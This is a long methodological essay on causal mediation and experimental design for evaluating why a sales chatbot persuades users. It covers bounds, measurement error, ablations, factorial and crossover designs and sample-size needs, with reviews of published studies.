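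Imai and colleagues' method only partly addresses confounding in conversational models. It covers confounders that exist before the treatment, such as keenness or ideology, but not ones the treatment creates, such as rapport. For a chatbot, the second kind may well be more important.

### Bounds without the assumption

In the linear model that Imai and colleagues use, the data are compatible with any indirect effect, from minus infinity to plus infinity, unless the analyst assumes something about ρ. A yes-or-no outcome such as a purchase limits the range, because no effect can exceed 100 percentage points, but the range is usually still very wide.

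Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024) show in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* that when treatment, mediator and outcome each take two values, and researchers assume only that the treatment was randomized, the range of possible indirect effects always includes positive values, negative values and zero. Applied to the store's records of version, chat length (long or short) and purchases, their formula gives an indirect effect between −84 and +16 points.

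The real examples look similar. In one experiment, people read and then summarized a story about an undocumented immigrant or a transgender person. This reduced prejudice by about 3 percentage points, on a measure that Blackwell and colleagues split at its median. The indirect effect through empathy could be anywhere from −39 to +50 points.

### Two weaker tests and their hidden assumptions

Researchers who distrust mediation analysis often check only whether the treatment changed the mediator. If the new version doesn't raise the number of claims, it seems that claims can't explain its extra sales. Blackwell and colleagues call this an intermediate outcome test. They found 161 papers that tested a mechanism in three leading political science journals from 2022 and 2023. Roughly 40% used this test, and only 10% used formal mediation analysis. Green, Ha and Bullock had themselves recommended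 measuring many intermediate outcomes, but they warned that this relies on important assumptions about effects being the same for everyone.

The average change in a mediator can be zero even when the mediator changes for individuals. Suppose the new version makes more claims to half of its users and fewer to the other half. If claims sway only the first half, the extra claims raise sales even though the average number of claims hasn't changed. To rule out a mechanism, researchers have to assume that the treatment doesn't raise the mediator for some people and lower it for others. This assumption narrows the range for the store's indirect effect to between −20 and +12 points, and for empathy to between −5 and +4.3.

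Blackwell and colleagues also suggest using machine learning to look for subgroups in which the treatment moved the mediator the wrong way. They found such subgroups for all four mediators in the prejudice experiment, including empathy. This check is only partial, because some individuals may have moved the wrong way even if no subgroup did on average.

Even with the one-direction assumption, the test can't show that a mechanism is at work. In an experiment with about 500 students in Chile, some toured a museum about the victims of the Pinochet dictatorship. The tour raised negative emotions by 46 percentage points and support for democratic institutions by 15, again on measures split at the median. The original researchers concluded that the emotional experience was an important pathway. Blackwell and colleagues found the one-direction assumption fairly plausible here, but the range of possible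 indirect effects still included zero. Visitors may have felt afraid and separately learned something that changed their minds. An evaluator who finds that a chatbot raised both its users' anxiety and its sales would be similarly unsure whether the anxiety increased the sales.

The other common test compares subgroups. If the new version increases purchases most among people who knew little about magnesium, an evaluator might conclude that it works by informing them. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Causal Mechanisms* (Fu and Slough, 2024) reviewed 222 quantitative articles published in the same three journals in 2021. More than half reported subgroup differences, and in 82% of those, the researchers interpreted the differences as evidence about mechanisms.

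This inference requires what Fu and Slough call an exclusion assumption, which is that the characteristic defining the subgroups does not alter the effect of any other mechanism. In the store's case, the assumption fails if people who know little about magnesium are also more susceptible to a warm tone, and they could easily be. Fu and Slough stress that this assumption is neither weaker nor stronger than sequential ignorability, so comparing subgroups is not a safer method.

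Finding no difference between subgroups doesn't rule out a mechanism either. The information may have had no effect, it may have helped everyone equally, or prior knowledge may have been the wrong characteristic to look at.

Yes-or-no outcomes create a further problem, even when the exclusion assumption holds. A person buys when her inclination to buy passes some threshold. Suppose the new version raises everyone's inclination equally, and people who already take vitamins tend to start just below the threshold while others start far below it. Purchases then rise much more among vitamin takers, although the mechanism worked identically in both groups. Fu and Slough give a voting example in which a treatment lowers turnout by 15 points in one group and leaves it unchanged in another, even though the characteristic that separates the groups is unrelated to the mechanism.

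They suggest measuring something closer to the inclination itself, such as how much a person is willing to pay. The store could ask users to name a price for the bottle after the chat, although what people say they would pay can differ from what they do at the checkout.

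## What is being tested when the treatment is a conversation?

Each user helps to write her conversation with an assistant, whereas a printed leaflet contains the same words for every reader. When the store assigns her to the new version, it chooses the model and the model's instructions, but the later replies also depend on her questions, which the store doesn't choose.

In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) imagine an experiment on whether civil conversation affects people's attitudes toward democratic institutions. A researcher randomly assigns participants to either a civil or an uncivil chatbot. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll both get the uncivil one. The therapist soon steers the chatbot toward civility, so that conversation contains little rudeness. The troll answers with an insult, and the exchange escalates. The two had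 the same assignment but very different conversations, because of traits that probably also affect their attitudes toward democratic institutions.

The experiment measures how assignment to the uncivil chatbot changes attitudes on average across therapists, trolls and everyone else, but not the effect of an uncivil conversation itself. A researcher who compares participants whose conversations turned uncivil with those whose conversations stayed civil is partly comparing trolls with therapists. Mediation analysis has the same problem when people who are keen to buy magnesium hear more claims, but the problem applies to any feature of a conversation, whether or not the researcher calls it a mediator.

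### Which part of the conversation is the treatment?

Fresh and Shin distinguish several effects that researchers often run together. In the store's terms, the main ones are as follows.

| What changes | Example question | What the estimate requires |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | What happens if a user gets the new version? | Random assignment, and no effect of one user's version on another user |
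| Opening message | Does a cheerful greeting sell more than a neutral one? | Random assignment of the greeting |
| Policy | What happens if the store runs one set of rules for replies instead of another? | Random assignment of the rules, which must stay the same from user to user |
| Single message | What if the fourth reply had mentioned the trial? | After identical conversations, the reply is as good as random, and both replies sometimes occur |
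| Feature | What does a warm conversation do? | Warmth is unrelated to anything else that affects purchases |
| Cumulative exposure | What do ten claims do, compared with four? | The same as for a feature, added up over the whole conversation |

A policy is the rule that turns the conversation so far into the next reply. It includes the model, its instructions and settings such as how much randomness goes into its wording. The policy has to stay fixed during the experiment, which is restrictive for a product that developers update or that remembers earlier users. In Fresh and Shin's example, a chatbot learns which arguments work on people who distrust elections and then uses them on later participants, who therefore get a different policy from the one the researcher set out to test.

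A company deciding which version to release needs to know the effect of a policy. That effect is much less useful for identifying a pathway, because it averages over many different conversations and many features of each. For example, a policy of civility might also make the chatbot seem more expert and keep people talking longer, so a positive effect wouldn't show that civility was responsible.

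Estimating the effect of one message mid-conversation is harder. The same sentence can mean different things depending on what came before. "I understand your concern about democratic institutions" sounds sincere after a long, respectful exchange and patronizing after several dismissive replies. Some replies also never follow certain conversations, so their effects in those conversations can't be compared with the effects of other replies.

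Fresh and Shin add that unrecorded traits of the user can bias the comparison even after identical conversations. This seems too pessimistic for an assistant that works only with text, because a user's traits can affect its replies only through its input. If the store keeps everything the model received, including its instructions and any stored information about the user, then replies to the same input can differ only because of randomness in text generation, which is unrelated to the user. But two long conversations are almost never identical, so the store has to group similar ones, for instance by topic and length, and within a group the replies can again depend on who the user is.

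One solution is to randomize the reply: at chosen points, software could pick at random between a reply that mentions the trial and one that doesn't. This estimates the effect of the reply at those points, including any effect on the rest of the conversation, but not its effect in conversations that never reach them.

Fresh and Shin also discuss treating random assignment as an "instrument", a source of random variation in something that the researcher can't assign directly. For the store, this means dividing the total effect of 8 points by the six extra claims, which gives 1.33 points per claim. The calculation is valid only if the version affects purchases through the number of claims and in no other way. This rules out any separate effect of tone and technique, which the evaluator wanted to measure. The calculation also requires the one-direction assumption, which here means that no user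 hears fewer claims because of the new version.

### Features that come together

Randomizing which message users receive doesn't isolate the effect of any one feature of the message. A reply with more facts is usually also longer, and it may sound more confident or less warm. If users who receive it buy more magnesium, any of these differences could be the reason.

*Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (Fong and Grimmer, 2023) analyzes this problem for fixed texts such as campaign advertisements. A latent treatment is a property of a text, such as its tone, that a researcher can change only by changing the text. Random assignment makes the readers of different texts comparable, but the texts may still differ in other properties. To estimate the effect of one property, the researcher has to assume either that the text's other properties are unrelated to it or that they don't affect the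 outcome on average.

One worked example concerns negative campaign ads and voter turnout. Half of the ads focus on policy positions and half don't. Negativity lowers turnout by 5 percentage points in one kind of ad and by 11 in the other, so its average effect is −8 points. But three quarters of the negative ads are of the kind that produces lower turnout even without negativity, compared with a third of the other ads. A simple comparison therefore shows 36% turnout after negative ads and 46.7% after the rest, a difference of −10.7 points, even though the researcher assigned the ads at random.

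Real experiments have the same weakness. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles with text-based treatments, published in two leading political science journals between 2015 and 2019. In 66% of the survey experiments, a property of the text other than the one being studied could have produced the result. One study compared an ethnic appeal to vote with a message about recycling, but only the appeal reminded people which month the election was in. Also, 97% of the survey experiments used a single text for each condition, so their results might not hold for other wordings of the same idea.

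Fong and Grimmer recommend writing many versions of each text, then measuring the properties other than the one being tested and adjusting for them. Their experiment tested whether Americans support protesters in Hong Kong more strongly after reading about existing US legal commitments to the territory. They varied the other arguments and the wording, which gave over 500,000 possible texts, and found that mentioning the commitments substantially raised support.

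Researchers who work with text can go back and measure every competing property, because all of them are in the text. A conversation transcript contains only some of these properties. It includes the assistant's tone and the length of its replies, but it may not show that the user slept badly or had already decided to buy.

Evaluators also have to decide which properties to adjust for. Fong and Grimmer advise against adjusting for consequences of the treatment, such as the harsh tone that comes with a negative ad. Evaluators face the same decision about length if adding the trial facts makes a reply longer. If they hold length fixed, they measure the effect of replacing other sentences with facts rather than the effect of adding facts.

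### Using language models to separate the features

Listing every competing property by hand is slow, and researchers can easily miss one. Several recent methods instead use a language model's numerical representation of the text. But a good representation also contains the property under study, so if researchers hold all of it fixed, no text with the trial facts will match any text without them, and the two kinds of text cannot be compared.

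In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) propose a way to separate the effect of one property of a text from the effects of its other properties. Researchers use a language model whose internals they can access to write the texts, or to repeat existing ones word for word, and save the numbers that represent each text inside the model. They train a second network to compress these numbers into a shorter summary that helps predict readers' responses beyond what the property of interest already predicts. They deliberately don't train it to predict the property itself. They then compare texts that have similar summaries but differ in the property.

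A test of the method used data from an earlier experiment in which people rated biographies of congressional candidates from 0 to 100. The method estimated that a military background raised ratings by 4.9 points, with an uncertainty range of 1.9 to 8.6. Two older methods gave estimates of −4.3 and +45.7 points on the same data, and the second is implausibly large for a 100-point scale.

The method depends on separability, Imai and Nakamura's term for being able to change the property without changing the other features that matter. In simulations where the property and a competing feature were overlapping topics, every method they tried did badly, including their own. One warning sign that separability fails is a summary that predicts almost perfectly whether a text has the property. For an assistant, the number of facts may be roughly separable from warmth, but selective emphasis, as in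 the one-sided list of facts about magnesium, is probably not separable from information.

Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, are more skeptical of these methods. In their tests, two methods based on language models did worse than adjusting for which words each text contained, apparently because the models' representations had encoded the property under study. They did not test Imai and Nakamura's method, which is meant to avoid this failure, but they object that an earlier version relied on an untestable assumption.

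In their alternative, participants wrote political arguments, and other participants edited them to be more or less humble while leaving the rest alone. This produced 1,830 texts, which readers evaluated 6,994 times. Anyone can compare an original with its edited version and judge whether the editor changed something else. Humble wording made arguments seem less aggressive, but also less informative and less persuasive. A change in tone can therefore affect how informative readers find an argument, even when the editor tries to keep the content the same.

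In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) change a property of the text by intervening inside the model that writes it. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often interpret these features individually. The researchers gradually turn up one feature while the model writes, a technique called steering. Steering also changes other things about the text, so they still have to adjust for those.

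To keep texts comparable, the study "residualizes" their numerical representation. It subtracts from each number the part that the steered feature predicts, then adjusts for what remains. In simulations with a known effect, this came much closer to that effect than adjusting for the full representation did. But the simulated readers responded to the residualized numbers themselves, which favors the method, and the study included no human responses.

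Residualizing can also remove the difference that the researcher needs to adjust for. Suppose replies with the trial facts average 150 words and replies without them average 100. After subtracting each group's average, a 150-word reply with the facts and a 100-word reply without them both count as average in length. The analysis treats them as equally long, so it still attributes any effect of the extra 50 words to the facts. Feldman and colleagues prove that the error can't exceed 2Lδ, where δ is the largest difference in other features that remains between the two groups after adjustment, and L is how strongly the outcome responds to such differences. In this example δ is still large, so the guarantee is weak.

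Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, estimate how the effect of a property depends on where it appears in a text. They reanalyzed the Hong Kong experiment and found that the effect of mentioning the US commitments depended on where the mention appeared. Their method requires separability to hold for each sentence. They warn that nobody could change a passage's ideological orientation while keeping its rhetoric, framing and content fixed, so a study of ideology has to count changes in those features as part of the treatment.

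*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) presents an algorithm that searches for the feature that changes the outcome most, such as the aspect of a course description that most increases enrollment. The researcher doesn't have to choose the property in advance, and can hold the content fixed and search only for differences in style. The search might reveal a persuasive technique that no evaluator had thought to look for. Someone would still have to read the high-scoring texts to decide which pathway the feature belongs to.

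None of these methods solves the problem of the therapist and the troll. Nakamura and Imai, for example, can treat each sentence as randomly assigned given the previous ones because they assign the whole text at random and the reader writes none of it. In a conversation, this assumption holds for a fixed opening message or a reply that the experimenter randomizes at a particular turn, but not for a complete transcript.

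### How evaluators measure the pathways

All of these analyses require measuring the property or mediator. In *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024) give the example of testing whether angry social media posts get more attention, where any bias in measuring anger can distort the estimated effect. Bias in measuring the facts, techniques or feelings in a chatbot conversation can do the same.

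For the information pathway, evaluators usually measure claim density by having a language model list and count the claims in the assistant's replies, and the model may also check whether they are true. The count depends on rules that can seem arbitrary, such as whether "Magnesium helps with sleep and muscle cramps" is one claim or two, and whether a repeated claim counts again. The result also describes what the assistant wrote, while the information pathway depends on what the user took in and believed, and someone who skims a reply with ten claims may remember only one.

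Persuasive techniques need more interpretation. The evaluator typically writes a codebook that defines each technique with examples, and a language model uses it to label the replies. This can work well when the assistant asks the user to make a small commitment, because the request appears in the transcript. It works less well for selective emphasis, because the transcript doesn't contain the facts that the assistant left out. Labels may also differ between models. For example, one model may label a frightening but accurate sentence about heart rhythm as emotional framing, while another gives it no label.

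Counting words is an easier way to measure emotion. A program counts the words in a transcript that appear on a list, such as "afraid" and "worried" for anxiety. The results are easy to reproduce, but a simple program counts "there's no need to be worried" as a sign of anxiety. It also measures emotional language rather than emotion, so it can miss the fear a calm message causes in a user or overestimate the effect of an emotional one.

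Asking users questions is the most direct way to measure the feelings and beliefs through which the model influences them. The store could ask a user how worried she is about her health, or quiz her on what the trial found. A quiz is better than asking whether she learned anything, because people are often poor judges of that. Asking why she bought the supplement is best avoided, since she may not know.

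Evaluators sometimes develop their categories from the same conversations they later analyze, and may settle on categories that happen to fit that set of users. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2022) recommends splitting the data, developing the measure on one part and estimating effects on the other.

### What measurement error does to the split

Random mistakes in measuring a mediator don't simply cancel out. They usually make its indirect effect look smaller and the direct effect look larger.

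Suppose that keenness plays no role in the store's experiment, so each claim adds 0.5 points. Half of the new version's users hear 8 claims and 15% of them buy, while the other half hear 12 and 17% buy. The program counting the claims, however, records 12 claims as 8 or 8 as 12 in a random quarter of conversations. Of the users it records as hearing 12 claims, three quarters heard 12 and one quarter heard 8, so their purchase rate is 0.75 × 17 + 0.25 × 15 = 16.5%.

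| | With true counts | With recorded counts |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers per 100 users at 8 claims | 15 | 15.5 |
| Buyers per 100 users at 12 claims | 17 | 16.5 |
| Increase per claim | 0.5 points | 0.25 points |
| Indirect effect of six extra claims | 3 points | 1.5 points |
| Direct effect | 5 points | 6.5 points |

If the program makes the same kind of mistake with the old version, its errors cancel in the averages, and it still counts six extra claims in the new version. The total effect is still 8 points, because the store measured purchases correctly. But the estimated effect of each claim is halved, which shifts 1.5 points from the claims to the direct effect. An evaluator who takes the direct effect as a measure of technique and emotion would overestimate how manipulative the new version is.

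A program this poor can look quite accurate when users of both versions are pooled. The correlation between true and recorded counts is then 0.85, mainly because the new version makes more claims and the program records more for it. Among users of the same version, the correlation is only 0.5, and this correlation determines how much the indirect effect shrinks. Evaluators should therefore check accuracy separately within each version.

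Measurement error can also make one pathway look more important than another. If a program counts claims almost perfectly but a single vague survey question measures worry, the estimated effect of worry will shrink more. When the two mediators tend to occur together, the estimated effect of claims may also include some of the effect of worry.

Mistakes that depend on the treatment can push the estimate in either direction. Suppose the new version sounds more confident, and the program wrongly counts two of its opinions as factual claims in each conversation. The new version then seems to make eight extra claims instead of six, and the estimated indirect effect rises from 3 points to 4. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) deals with a similar problem for outcomes that researchers can't observe directly, and assumes that the treatment doesn't affect the measurement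 errors and that the errors are unrelated to the true values. The same two conditions matter when measuring mediators.

### Why the timing of questions matters

Asking users about a mediator after the outcome has occurred is especially risky because the outcome can change their answers. Someone who has just bought magnesium may say she learned a lot from the assistant, since that makes the purchase seem sensible.

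Suppose the new version taught nobody anything, but 80% of buyers and 40% of other users say afterward that they learned something useful. The new version has more buyers, so 46.4% of its users report learning, compared with 43.2% for the old version. Within each version, users who report learning are also much more likely to have bought. From these two patterns, the standard regression method estimates an indirect effect through learning of about half a percentage point, even though no learning occurred.

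The store should therefore ask immediately after the chat, before the user decides whether to buy. But asking people about worry can make them worried, and quizzing them about the trial can remind them of it. To check for this, the store can ask a random half of users and compare their purchases with those of the other half.

### Correcting the measure with a hand-coded sample

If people can count the claims more accurately than the program, the store can have them do so for a random sample of conversations from each version, without telling them which version wrote the replies or whether the user bought anything.

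In the example, they would find that conversations recorded as having 12 claims actually average 11, and those recorded as having 8 actually average 9. So a recorded difference of four claims corresponds to a true difference of two. Purchases differ by 1 point between these groups, so each claim adds 0.5 points, and the estimated indirect effect is again 3 points.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because the store also has to estimate the program's error rate. If people check 200 conversations and find mistakes in a quarter of them, the margin of error on that rate is about plus or minus 6 percentage points. That uncertainty alone means the indirect effect could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 3.9 points.

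The method also assumes that the human counts are correct and that the program's mistakes are unrelated to purchases once the true count is known. Having two people code each conversation independently can test the first assumption, since frequent disagreement shows that the human counts contain errors. Agreement is weaker evidence that the counts are correct, because two coders who follow the same poor codebook can make the same mistakes. Using a second language model instead of people carries a similar risk.

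Correcting the measurement doesn't remove confounding. If keen users hear more claims and each claim adds only 0.2 points, as in the earlier example, the true indirect effect is 1.2 points. Correcting with the hand-coded sample would still raise the estimate from 1.5 to 3 points, because it restores the full correlation between claims and purchases, including the part due to keenness. The uncorrected estimate would be closer to the truth, but only because two errors happened to offset each other.

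## How can an experiment change one pathway and leave the others alone?

When an evaluator only measures the number of claims users hear, keen users distort the result because they hear more of them. An experimenter can avoid this by controlling what the model does, for example by telling one copy of the assistant to leave out the trial facts, and assigning users to copies at random so that each copy gets about the same share of keen users. The main risk is that the instruction also changes other parts of the assistant's responses.

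### Removing one ingredient

An ablation is an experimental condition that removes one part of the model's behavior to see whether the effect shrinks. The easiest way to do this is to add a line to the model's instructions, such as "do not mention any studies". The difference in purchases between the full and ablated versions estimates the effect of that line, including everything it changes later in the conversation. This estimate doesn't require measuring a mediator or assuming sequential ignorability. But to attribute the difference to the missing facts, the store has to assume that the line changed nothing else that affects purchases.

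Clinical researchers use the same logic. *Ten Ways to Improve the Use of Statistical Mediation Analysis* describes a "blockage design" for a therapy that may reduce anxiety by changing distorted thoughts. Researchers block the change in thoughts for a random group of treated patients and check whether the benefit disappears.

A drug trial with a placebo is similar. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* explains that the placebo removes the active ingredient but leaves patients' expectations the same, so the trial isolates the ingredient's effect without measuring expectations. This fails if side effects reveal who got the drug. Users can also notice that something is wrong with an ablated assistant. A user who asks for evidence and gets an evasive answer may become suspicious and decide not to buy, and the store would attribute the lost sale to the missing facts rather than her suspicion.

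### Testing two ingredients together

A factorial experiment tests every combination of two or more ingredients. Suppose the store randomly assigns users to four versions of the assistant and gets these results.

| Buyers per 100 users | Without trial facts | With trial facts |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 10 | 16 |
| Warm tone | 13 | 21 |

Facts and warmth together add 11 percentage points. Facts account for 6 of them (55%) if the store adds facts to the neutral version, and 8 (73%) if it adds them to the warm version. Warmth accounts for 3 points without facts and 5 with them. As in the earlier table of tone and facts, the separate effects don't add up to the total. They sum to 9 points if each is measured without the other, and 13 if each is measured with the other present. The 2-point gap from the total is the interaction, the extra effect that facts have when the tone is warm.

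Researchers often report main effects, which average an ingredient's effect over both levels of the other. Here they are 7 points for facts and 4 for warmth, which add up to 11 only because averaging assigns half of the interaction to each ingredient.

The interaction also depends on the scale. Facts multiply purchases by 1.60 in the neutral version and by 1.62 in the warm one, so an analyst using ratios would find almost no interaction. Data Colada warns that an interaction can even be positive in a logit regression, a common method for yes-or-no outcomes, and negative in the outcome itself. A store that cares about the number of buyers should report the interaction in percentage points.

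An interaction between two ingredients doesn't show that one works through the other. Because the experimenter sets both tone and facts, the experiment can show that warmth makes facts more effective, but not that warmth leads users to ask for more facts. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, give the example of a study that used magnetic pulses to suppress a brain region while people accepted or rejected offers of money. Suppression had a larger effect on responses to unfair offers than to fair ones, but this doesn't establish that unfair offers influence people through that region.

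*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes a two-by-two experiment with 407 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read that experts had recommended a risk budget for a fictional city's flood barrier, then talked with an assistant that gave everyone the same counterarguments. The assistant was either neutral or warm, and the warm version used greetings, praise and emojis. For some participants in each tone group, the assistant also tailored its explanations to their work, studies or hobbies.

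The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. On a 100-point scale, warmth alone and tailoring alone each weakened this effect by about 7 points. But the interaction between them offset about 11 of those 14 points, so the assistant with both features was roughly as persuasive as the plain one. These estimates imply that adding warmth to the tailored assistant made it about 4 points more persuasive. A researcher who had only removed warmth from the assistant with both features would probably have concluded that warmth makes an assistant more persuasive.

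### Checking what the instruction changed

A manipulation check tests whether the intended feature changed and whether others changed too. In the flood-barrier experiment, participants rated the warm assistants as warmer and the tailored ones as more personalized, as intended. But tailoring also made the neutral assistant seem warmer and added about 21 words to its answers. Warmth and tailoring both made answers easier to read.

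When Yazan and colleagues adjusted for length and readability, the interaction between warmth and tailoring remained, but their separate effects were no longer statistically significant. They point out that the adjustment can't show what caused those separate effects, because warmth and tailoring themselves changed length and readability. Length is unlikely to explain the interaction, since tailoring added the same number of words with and without warmth.

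A check should cover the transcripts as well as users' impressions, because a model that has to leave something out usually replaces it with something else. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) found that a model told to argue against conspiracy theories without evidence used more stories instead. Such an ablation compares facts with stories rather than with nothing. One remedy is to add a condition with both the facts and the extra stories and compare it with the ablated version, which would come closer to isolating the effect of the facts.

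### Necessary, sufficient or contributing

An ingredient is necessary for an effect if the effect disappears without it, and sufficient if it produces the effect without the other ingredients under test. It contributes if it changes the size of the effect in at least one combination. Necessity and sufficiency are only meaningful for an effect of a stated size. In the store's two-by-two example, facts are sufficient for an increase of 6 points. They are necessary for an increase of 5 points, because warmth alone adds only 3, but not for an increase of 3. Both ingredients contribute, and both are necessary for the full increase of 11 points.

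Removing ingredients one at a time can miss those that substitute for each other. Suppose 10% of users buy when the assistant offers neither facts nor warmth, and 16% buy when it offers either or both. Starting from the version with both, removing only the facts leaves the rate at 16%, as does removing only the warmth. An evaluator who ran only these two ablations might conclude that neither ingredient matters, although each is enough to produce the whole effect. She would also have to test removing both.

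### Increasing a trait in steps

An experimenter can also vary how much of a feature the AI's responses have. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) combined two levels of detail with three levels of confidence. Testing several levels shows how an effect changes as the feature increases, which an ablation can't show because it only compares responses with and without the feature.

Suppose the store tests versions with 0, 5, 10 and 20 facts, and 10%, 14%, 16% and 16% of users buy, respectively. Cutting from 20 facts to 10 has no effect, but cutting from 10 to 0 lowers the purchase rate by 6 percentage points. If one evaluator ran the first comparison and another ran the second, they would seem to disagree about whether facts matter, even though both measured correctly.

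Prompts give only rough control over how strongly a model shows a trait, since a model told to give ten facts may give seven. Steering vectors, which adjust a trait inside the model, allow finer steps. But even if purchases rise smoothly with the number of facts, the cause could be the length of the replies, because replies with more facts tend to be longer.

### Setting the mediator directly

Ablations and factorial experiments show what happens when a developer changes the model's conduct. They don't show how much of the new version's effect passed through a mediator that nobody interfered with. The "causal chain" approach tries to establish this with two experiments, one showing that the new version changes the mediator and another showing that the mediator changes purchases. Like the older regression method, it can mislead when users respond differently from one another. Imai and colleagues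 point out that it can even get the direction of the mediated effect wrong.

Suppose the old version gives short answers to 60% of users and long answers to the other 40%, and the new version switches each group to the other length. Compared with short answers, long answers lower the purchase rate by 5 points in the first group and raise it by 20 points in the second. Switching to the new version then lowers the overall purchase rate by 11 points through answer length, because each group gets the length that makes it less likely to buy. This happens even though long answers raise the purchase rate by 5 points on average across all users and the new version gives them to more people.

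In the **parallel design**, the store randomly divides users between two experiments. One randomizes only the version, and the other randomizes both the version and the number of claims. Suppose the total effect is 8 points, as in the earlier example, and the new version leads by 5 points whenever the number of claims is the same. The indirect effect is then 8 − 5 = 3 points.

This calculation relies on two assumptions. The first, consistency, is that a user reacts to six claims in the same way whether the experimenter fixed the number or it arose naturally. Consistency would fail if the assistant refused to answer a question because it had reached its limit. The second is that, for every user, the claims have the same effect under both versions. Equal average effects aren't enough. Imai and colleagues describe a population in which the average effects are equal, but the design gives an indirect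 effect of zero when the true effect is 100 percentage points.

Without the no-interaction assumption, the parallel design gives only a range for the indirect effect. Imai and colleagues simulated a population based on an experiment in which a negative news story about a Latino immigrant raised both anxiety and opposition to immigration. The true indirect effect through anxiety, with everyone reading that story, was 30 points. Randomizing only the story gave a range of −18 to +83 points, while the parallel design gave +9 to +69. The parallel design therefore showed that the effect was positive but left its size very uncertain.

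In a **crossover design**, each user tries both versions in random order. The store records how many claims she hears from the first version, then has the second version make exactly that many. A user who hears 3 claims from the old version then hears 3 from the new one, which puts her in the in-between condition. If 13% of these users buy in that condition, compared with 16% of users who start with the new version and hear its usual number of claims, the indirect effect is 3 percentage points.

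The crossover design needs no assumption about interactions, but it does require consistency and that the earlier conversation not affect the later purchase. A user who bought magnesium last week, for example, probably won't need more. The store can partly test for such an effect by letting a random group use the second version without fixing the claims, and comparing them with users who started with that version. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) suggests leaving weeks between the two sessions, though this often costs more.

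Another solution is to show the two texts to different people. Imai and colleagues propose this for studying racial discrimination in hiring. Researchers would take real résumés from Black applicants, change only the names, to ones that sound white, and send the two versions to different, randomly matched employers. The store could likewise take single replies from the old version, rewrite them in the new version's tone with the same facts, and show the originals and the rewrites to different groups.

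### Encouraging a change in the mediator

Experimenters can't directly set a mediator such as a user's worry or attention the way they set the number of claims. They can instead use an encouragement design, which randomly nudges people toward a different level of the mediator. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) recommends encouragement designs for such cases.

Suppose the store wants to know how reading about the trial affects purchases. For a random half of users, the assistant adds the line "Would you like to see the evidence?" In that half, 50% of users read about the trial and 15% make a purchase, compared with 30% and 14% in the other half. The line therefore leads another 20% of users to read about the trial. If the line affects purchases only through reading, these users account for the whole 1-point increase in purchases, so reading raises their purchase rate by 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5 points.

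The random offer is an instrument here, and the calculation is valid only if the offer affects purchases through that mediator alone. Suppose the line also makes the store seem honest, which adds another half point to purchases among everyone who sees it. The increase is then 1.5 points, and the calculation gives 7.5 points instead of 5, because dividing by 0.20 turns the half-point error into one of 2.5 points. A weaker nudge would magnify the error further.

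The nudge must also not have the opposite of its intended effect on anyone. Imai and colleagues consider raising anxiety by asking people to write about an event that made them anxious, but writing about it might relieve some people's anxiety. The task could also influence participants' views directly if they took it as a hint that the study was about the negative side of immigration.

To learn about the indirect effect, an experiment must combine encouragement with random assignment of the version. The parallel encouragement design randomizes the nudge in one experiment and omits it in another, and generally gives a range of possible effects for people who respond to the nudge. The crossover encouragement design gives each user both versions in turn, and nudges a random group to keep the mediator at its earlier level. If the mediator and outcome each have two values and nothing carries over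 between sessions, this design gives a single estimate for people who respond to the nudge. In both designs, these people may differ from other users, as those who read the evidence only when invited may differ from those who always or never read it.

### How many users the experiment needs

Estimating an interaction takes far more users than estimating a main effect. Suppose the store divides N users equally among the four versions in a two-by-two experiment, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome within each group. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate varies by chance, is then as follows:

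Main effect (two groups of N/2): √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

Interaction (four groups of N/4): √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The interaction's standard error is twice as large as the main effect's. Halving a standard error takes four times as many users, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times the sample. Detecting one half as large takes 16 times the sample, because the standard error has to fall to a quarter of its original size.

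*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that it assumes an interaction is typically half as large as the main effect. This holds if a treatment adds 25 points in one group and 15 in another, which gives a main effect of 20 and an interaction of 10. If the treatment adds 40 points in one group and nothing in the other, estimating the interaction takes no more people than estimating the main effect.

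In the store's example, the main effect of facts is 7 points and the interaction is 2, so detecting the interaction takes 49 times as many users. The store needs about 800 users for an 80% chance of detecting the main effect at the usual significance level, and about 40,000 for the same chance of detecting the interaction.

An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. If it detects one, the estimate will be more than three times too large on average, because only overestimates are big enough to be statistically significant. The flood-barrier experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a standardized interaction of 0.24 but found one of 0.20, so the true interaction may well be smaller.

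### When an ablation finds no difference

A small experiment can miss a pathway that matters. In the store's two-by-two example, removing warmth from the full version lowers purchases from 21% to 16%. With 200 users in each group, the store would miss this difference about three times in four. It would need about 940 users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, the ablations that detected no loss had an 80% chance of detecting one only if it exceeded half of the original effect.

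Researchers can also go wrong by testing each version separately against a control. Suppose the full version sells significantly more than the control and the ablated version doesn't. Concluding from this that the two effects differ is a common mistake, which Data Colada describes. The ablated version may have narrowly missed significance, so the store has to compare the two versions directly.

The store should decide in advance how large a contribution would matter, then report the range of losses that fits the data. If it cares about contributions of 2 points or more, a result of 1 point, plus or minus 7, can't rule the pathway out. Even if the estimate is precise and near zero, the store still needs to check whether the instruction barely changed the model's tone, or whether the facts made up for the missing warmth.

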